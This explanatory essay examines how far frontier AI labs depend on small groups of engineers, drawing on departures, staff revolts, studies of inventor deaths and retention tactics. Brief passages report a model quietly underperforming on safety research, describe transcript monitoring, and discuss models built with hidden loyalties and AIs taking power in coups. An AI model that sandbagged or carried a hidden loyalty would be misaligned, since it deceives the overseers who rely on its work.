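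EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic grew from roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so many of the new employees may work in sales or support. The headcount figures cover the whole company, so the number of people who work on training could have risen or fallen.

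Anthropic has a good financial reason to keep hiring researchers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $3.2 billion on staff and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. A researcher who found a way to cut the latter by half a per cent would have saved about $45 million in those six months. If AI helps researchers find such savings faster, each researcher becomes more valuable.

Competition could also use up the labour that AI saves. In the earlier illustration, 45 people with AI did the work of a hundred. If rivals' agents make the frontier move twice as fast, a laboratory has to make twice as many improvements a year to keep up, and at the same effort per improvement it needs about 90 people. Agents would help much more with reproducing an old model, because that target does not move.

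Using AI for development could make the smallest blocking group larger or smaller. An engineer who can use Claude to work on unfamiliar software covers more functions, as cross-training did for the hypothetical team of twelve, which makes a run harder to stop. But people may also lose track of systems they no longer write. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." According to IT之家, monitoring software flags about 100,000 of the agents' transcripts a week for further checks and passes only about 50 of them to people. If only two or three engineers still understand a piece of software well enough to repair it when Claude can't, the blocking group is very small.

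### Forecasts

Anthropic expects AI to take over much more of the work. Its June essay describes three possible futures. In the first, which the company thinks unlikely, progress stalls while today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results, so a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks development is probably heading toward this second future. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mostly check the work. The forecast is based partly on internal figures such as lines of code, which overstate how much AI has helped so far.

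Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's automation figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight-line projection, from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, wouldn't reach 100 per cent until about February 2028, and both projections rest on only a few months of measurements. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers a drastic acceleration imminent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

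If these forecasts are right, a frontier run might need only a few researchers to supervise it, plus the people who operate the data centre. The laboratory would then depend on its models doing the work properly, which isn't guaranteed. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models did worse work on some safety research, with no mention of this in its output.

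## What happens when key people leave or refuse

Engineers can resign, or stay and refuse to do the work. The models a laboratory trains afterwards are better evidence of how much it needed them than their place on a contributor list. Several laboratories have lost senior people since 2023, and most kept releasing models. These cases are harder to interpret than they seem, though, because people rarely leave at random or all at once.

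### Laboratories that lost senior people

Of the 14 people credited on Meta's February 2023 paper about its first Llama model, 11 had left the company by May 2025. Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* traced them through their LinkedIn profiles. Seven had left by June 2023, and an eighth left that November. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and the largest Llama 3 model a year later.

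Llama 2 is weak evidence because three of the seven left in June, when most of the work must already have been done. Llama 3 is a better test because only five of the 14 are on its contributor list. By Raschka's calculation, it was still just 71 days behind the best closed models, so Meta could evidently do without the others by then.

But the 11 left over a period of about two years, after an average of more than five years at Meta. They had time to teach colleagues and leave working code, and most of the people credited on Llama 2 stayed for Llama 3. Nobody knows what would have happened if eight authors had quit on the same day.

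Meta's success without them doesn't mean they were ordinary engineers either. Five of the 11 founded or joined the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral in December 2023, six months after three of them left Meta. The departures don't explain Llama 4's poor reception very well, because most of them came before Llama 3, which was a success. But Naman Goyal, the one person on all four of Meta's earlier lists, left two months before Llama 4 came out.

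The people who left OpenAI were more senior. Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024 and John Schulman, another co-founder, in August. On 25 September three more leaders said they were leaving: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer; Bob McGrew, the chief research officer; and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training. The full version of o1 came out about ten weeks later, and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI had started both projects before September, so the people who left may have already made their main contributions. Gurman and Wagner (2025) report that four more researchers, including the head of OpenAI's perception team, went to Meta in June 2025. GPT-5 came out in August. GPT-5.2, one of the leading models in early 2026, is better evidence that OpenAI could replace the leaders who left in 2024, though by then it also had far more staff and chips.

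At xAI, all 11 people who founded the company with Elon Musk have reportedly left. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025. Tony Wu, who was responsible for foundation models and reasoning, left in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). The last two left in March, including Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). xAI released Grok 4.5 about four months later.

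Four months is short enough that Kroiss may have overseen much of Grok 4.5's pretraining. Musk said in August that xAI had fallen behind, which might suggest that the departures hurt the company, but xAI's problems might equally have caused the departures. In March, Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quoted Musk as saying that xAI "was not built right first time around". If so, some co-founders may have left because the company was already doing badly, or because Musk wanted different people.

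*Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (Geopolitechs, 2026) reports that Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned on 3 March 2026 and that the head of post-training left the same day. The head of Qwen's programming models had left in January. Alibaba had a second team to fall back on, but its chief executive was addressing an emergency staff meeting about 12 hours after Lin announced the resignation, according to Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, so the company clearly thought the loss mattered.

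Alibaba assigns different teams to the same important project. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source who said that Lin, the head of Qwen, had been competing with a researcher called Steven Hoi. A company that pays for two teams can probably replace either leader quickly, but the competition also seems to have been one of the reasons Lin left.

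### Scientists and inventors who died

In all these cases, the effect of a departure is hard to separate from the reasons for it. People leave companies that are already in trouble, or wait until a project is finished, and employers try hardest to keep the people they can least spare. Economists get around this by studying unexpected deaths, which are unrelated to how the work was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared the change in each collaborator's output with that of a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had not died. The surviving collaborators' quality-adjusted publications fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover.

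The average star had 47 collaborators in the data, so their combined loss was roughly the output of two to four average collaborators, on top of the loss of the star's own output. Collaborators who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most. Those who had worked with the star recently or often did not lose significantly more than the rest, which is evidence against the explanation that the star's death left a gap in current teams. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

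A star scientist's death can also make room for other people. Azoulay and others later studied 452 such deaths and found that scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more in the star's subfield afterwards, Inside Higher Ed reports.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, did something similar for American inventors, using patents and tax records. They found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. They then compared what happened to the two groups' co-inventors:

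effect = (change for co-inventors of the dead) − (change for co-inventors of the living)

"Team-Specific Capital and Innovation" compared US inventors whose co-inventor had died prematurely with similar inventors whose co-inventor had not. Eight years after the death, the first group's earnings had risen by about $7,000 less than the second group's, a gap of about 4 per cent of earnings. Their citation-weighted patents were 15 per cent lower. The gap widened gradually, partly because inventions already under way kept producing patents for a while.

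The losses were larger when two people had worked together a lot, and much larger when the dead inventor was among the most cited 2 per cent. Inventors at the same employer who had never shared a patent with the person who died lost nothing and patented slightly more, perhaps because a promotion or a budget had become available.

A training run is a company's project, so the effect of a departure on the firm matters more than its effect on one colleague's career. *Filling the Gap* uses the deaths of 845 inventors in Germany to separate the two. Surviving collaborators' quality-weighted patents fell by 14 per cent when the dead inventor had worked for another organisation, but barely changed on average when both had worked for the same one. Employers that documented knowledge well and were good at hiring coped best, but losing a very productive colleague still did real damage.

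*Death and Turmoil in R&D Teams* (Åstebro, Ejermo and Toivanen, 2023) studied whole research departments at Swedish companies. These averaged 148 people, about the size of Google's pretraining group. On average, a death had no effect on how many others left, how many people the company hired or what it paid those who stayed, which the researchers call "almost perfect substitution of talent". About 16 people left such a department each year anyway, so managers were used to replacing them. However, the study didn't measure output, so the work may have suffered even where staffing held steady.

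Workers with rare skills are harder to replace. Jäger and Heining, in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, examined 34,000 worker deaths in Germany and found that replacement costs were higher for specialised workers and where few similar people were available to hire. *Lost Knowledge and New Products* (Akerman and Holzheu, 2026) found that in Sweden the death of a worker with average experience of a product cut the firm's chance of starting to make it by about 27 per cent. A laboratory repeating a familiar run is more like the departments in Åstebro and colleagues' study, while one trying a new architecture, with only two or three people who can write the kernels for it, is more like the firms in Akerman and Holzheu's.

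These studies suggest that a group of 150 can usually absorb one departure, unless the person is exceptional or has a skill that almost nobody else has. They can't show what happens when thirty people leave together. They also measure output over years, whereas a company whose run breaks halfway through may have only days to find someone who can fix it.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The closest a frontier laboratory has come to a mass refusal was at OpenAI in November 2023, and it lasted less than a week. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned that day, as did the senior researchers Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor. Pachocki was director of research and Madry led the preparedness team, which assessed dangerous abilities, Sun Journal reports. Pachocki had led the development of GPT-4, according to *OpenAI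 Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future*, a press report reposted by khademul746 (2023).

The resignations didn't change the board's mind. On Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. It had around 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever signed too, although he had been on the board that dismissed Altman.

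Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI subsidiary, and the signatories' letter said Microsoft had promised jobs there to every OpenAI employee, according to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

The employees' threat to leave was large enough to stop any run. GPT-4's credits list 24 people who looked after its pretraining. If 97 per cent of such a group had left, at most one person would have stayed. The 23 employees who didn't sign might have included a few people able to restart a job, but hardly enough to finish a new run.

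No training run stopped, so the episode doesn't show how long OpenAI would have needed to recover. It's also unclear how much the staff contributed to the board's defeat, since investors and Microsoft were pressing for Altman's return too. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

The staff were also refusing to work for a particular board, and were willing to keep building the same kind of model at Microsoft. Their threat was believable because they had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers, so the staff could probably have resumed work within months. Engineers who objected to the work itself couldn't count on a rival to hire them all. They would have to give up their pay or find jobs elsewhere one by one, and other laboratories would continue the work.

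### The chance that enough people refuse

Engineers who want to stop a run need enough of the right colleagues to agree. The two hypothetical groups from Google's case show how much the size of the blocking group matters. In one, all three kernel programmers would have to refuse, and in the other, 26 of the 30 people who could look after a run would have to. The table assumes that each person decides independently.

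| Chance that each person refuses | All three kernel programmers refuse | At least 26 of the 30 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 97% | 91% | 99.8% |

When opinion is evenly divided, the three kernel programmers have a small chance of stopping the run, and the larger pool has almost none. When support is as high as in OpenAI's letter, the pool is more likely to succeed, because it can stop the run even if four of its members don't join in, whereas a single loyal kernel programmer is enough to keep the run going.

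People don't really decide independently. The signatures at OpenAI rose by about half in a day, and somebody who hesitates when 50 colleagues have signed may find it hard not to sign when 700 have. This makes very large refusals more likely than the table suggests. Colleagues' influence on each other can also prevent a refusal, if everybody waits for somebody else to go first.

Replacement time determines how much a refusal costs the employer. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each month's delay costs a laboratory $100 million. The most it should be willing to pay each person to prevent a walkout is then:

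highest payment per person = cost of delay per month × months to replace the group / people in the group

If the company would need ten months to replace six people, each could ask for up to $167 million. If it could replace them in one month, the limit falls to $17 million each. With 300 people and ten months, the limit is about $3.3 million each. These figures don't depend on whether the technical report credits 200 people or 3,000.

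The departures from Meta are consistent with this. If a company has two experts in a subject and needs six months to replace either, it will always have at least one if they leave a year apart, but it will have none for six months if they leave in the same week. Eleven resignations spread over two years may therefore do less harm than two experts in the same subject resigning at once.

### Paying, watching and confining a small group

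The smaller the group that can block a training run, the more leverage each member has. If six people can stop a run, they only need to trust each other, and nobody can replace them in time. People who hope that engineers will restrain their employers or a government can cite this.

But an employer can also concentrate on those six and pay them more, as Meta has shown it is willing to do. Fortune (2024) describes Mark Zuckerberg writing personal emails to researchers at Google DeepMind. Even at $100 million each, the scale of Meta's largest reported offers in 2025, ten people would cost $1 billion, or about 1.4 per cent of Meta's capital spending that year. Winning over several thousand electricians and technicians with life-changing sums would cost far more.

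Money doesn't persuade everyone to stay or cooperate. Researchers also care about access to computing power and influence over what their company builds, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Employers control both and can give them to people who cooperate. They can also choose loyal people for the most sensitive jobs, and can monitor a dozen engineers far more closely than a thousand. Employers can also use contracts to hold people. When Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's large models, left for ByteDance in 2024, Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement (Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI model chief resigns* (2026)).

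Governments can go further. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* summarises a 2025 report by The Information that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they couldn't leave China without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Officials in DeepSeek's home province also reportedly told headhunters to stop recruiting there (Noqta (2026)).

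The limits seem to have spread since. In May 2026, Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, citing Bloomberg, reported that researchers, founders and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba, needed official approval to travel abroad. These accounts mostly repeat two original reports, by The Information and Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. They also give different dates for the start of DeepSeek's controls, which The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* puts in 2026. Some restrictions probably exist, but how many people they cover is much less certain.

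The stated purpose of DeepSeek's limits on its staff is to protect secrets, and they don't seem to have locked people into their jobs. The credits for V3 and V4 imply that DeepSeek lost about 8 to 10 per cent of its engineers a year, close to the 11 per cent in the Swedish departments that Åstebro and colleagues studied. Without the limits, DeepSeek might have lost more people, since foreign rivals would have been free to recruit them.

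A travel ban doesn't stop an engineer from resigning, working slowly or failing to mention a fault. But it does make refusing riskier, because the engineer can't leave the country afterwards. A rival's offer of jobs for everyone emboldened OpenAI's staff, and such an offer is much less useful if the rival is abroad.

### If AI takes the place of cooperators

All of this assumes that employers and rulers still need people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that they may soon need far fewer. In the past, soldiers and officials could refuse to help someone seize power. AI systems that do their work wouldn't have to be persuaded if their developers had built them to obey one person. Similarly, a laboratory's chief executive whose models can do the research no longer needs the researchers' consent, and could have the models build a hidden loyalty into their successors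 while few people could notice.

A sceptic can reply that this moves the dependence somewhere else. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup leader would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so the leader might lose power to the AI. A leader who took this risk seriously would want engineers to test and repair the system. Those engineers could refuse, or lie about what they found, and because so few people could check their work, they might be a very small blocking group.

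This reply is reassuring only if would-be rulers are cautious. An overconfident one might dismiss the engineers and rely on the AI anyway, which would remove the human check whether or not the AI proved loyal. A practical reply is that AI still needs people to develop new models and keep data centres running.

Researchers who refuse to train the next model don't disable the current one, so a ruler whose existing models are already good enough can wait as long as it takes to replace them. Technicians and power engineers could still shut the models down, but their employer can replace them sooner than researchers, at least a few at a time. If the models are also good enough to train their successors, researchers can be replaced faster too, possibly almost immediately. Researchers therefore have the most leverage before that happens. Some already expect to lose it, and told Axios that they see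 a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium.
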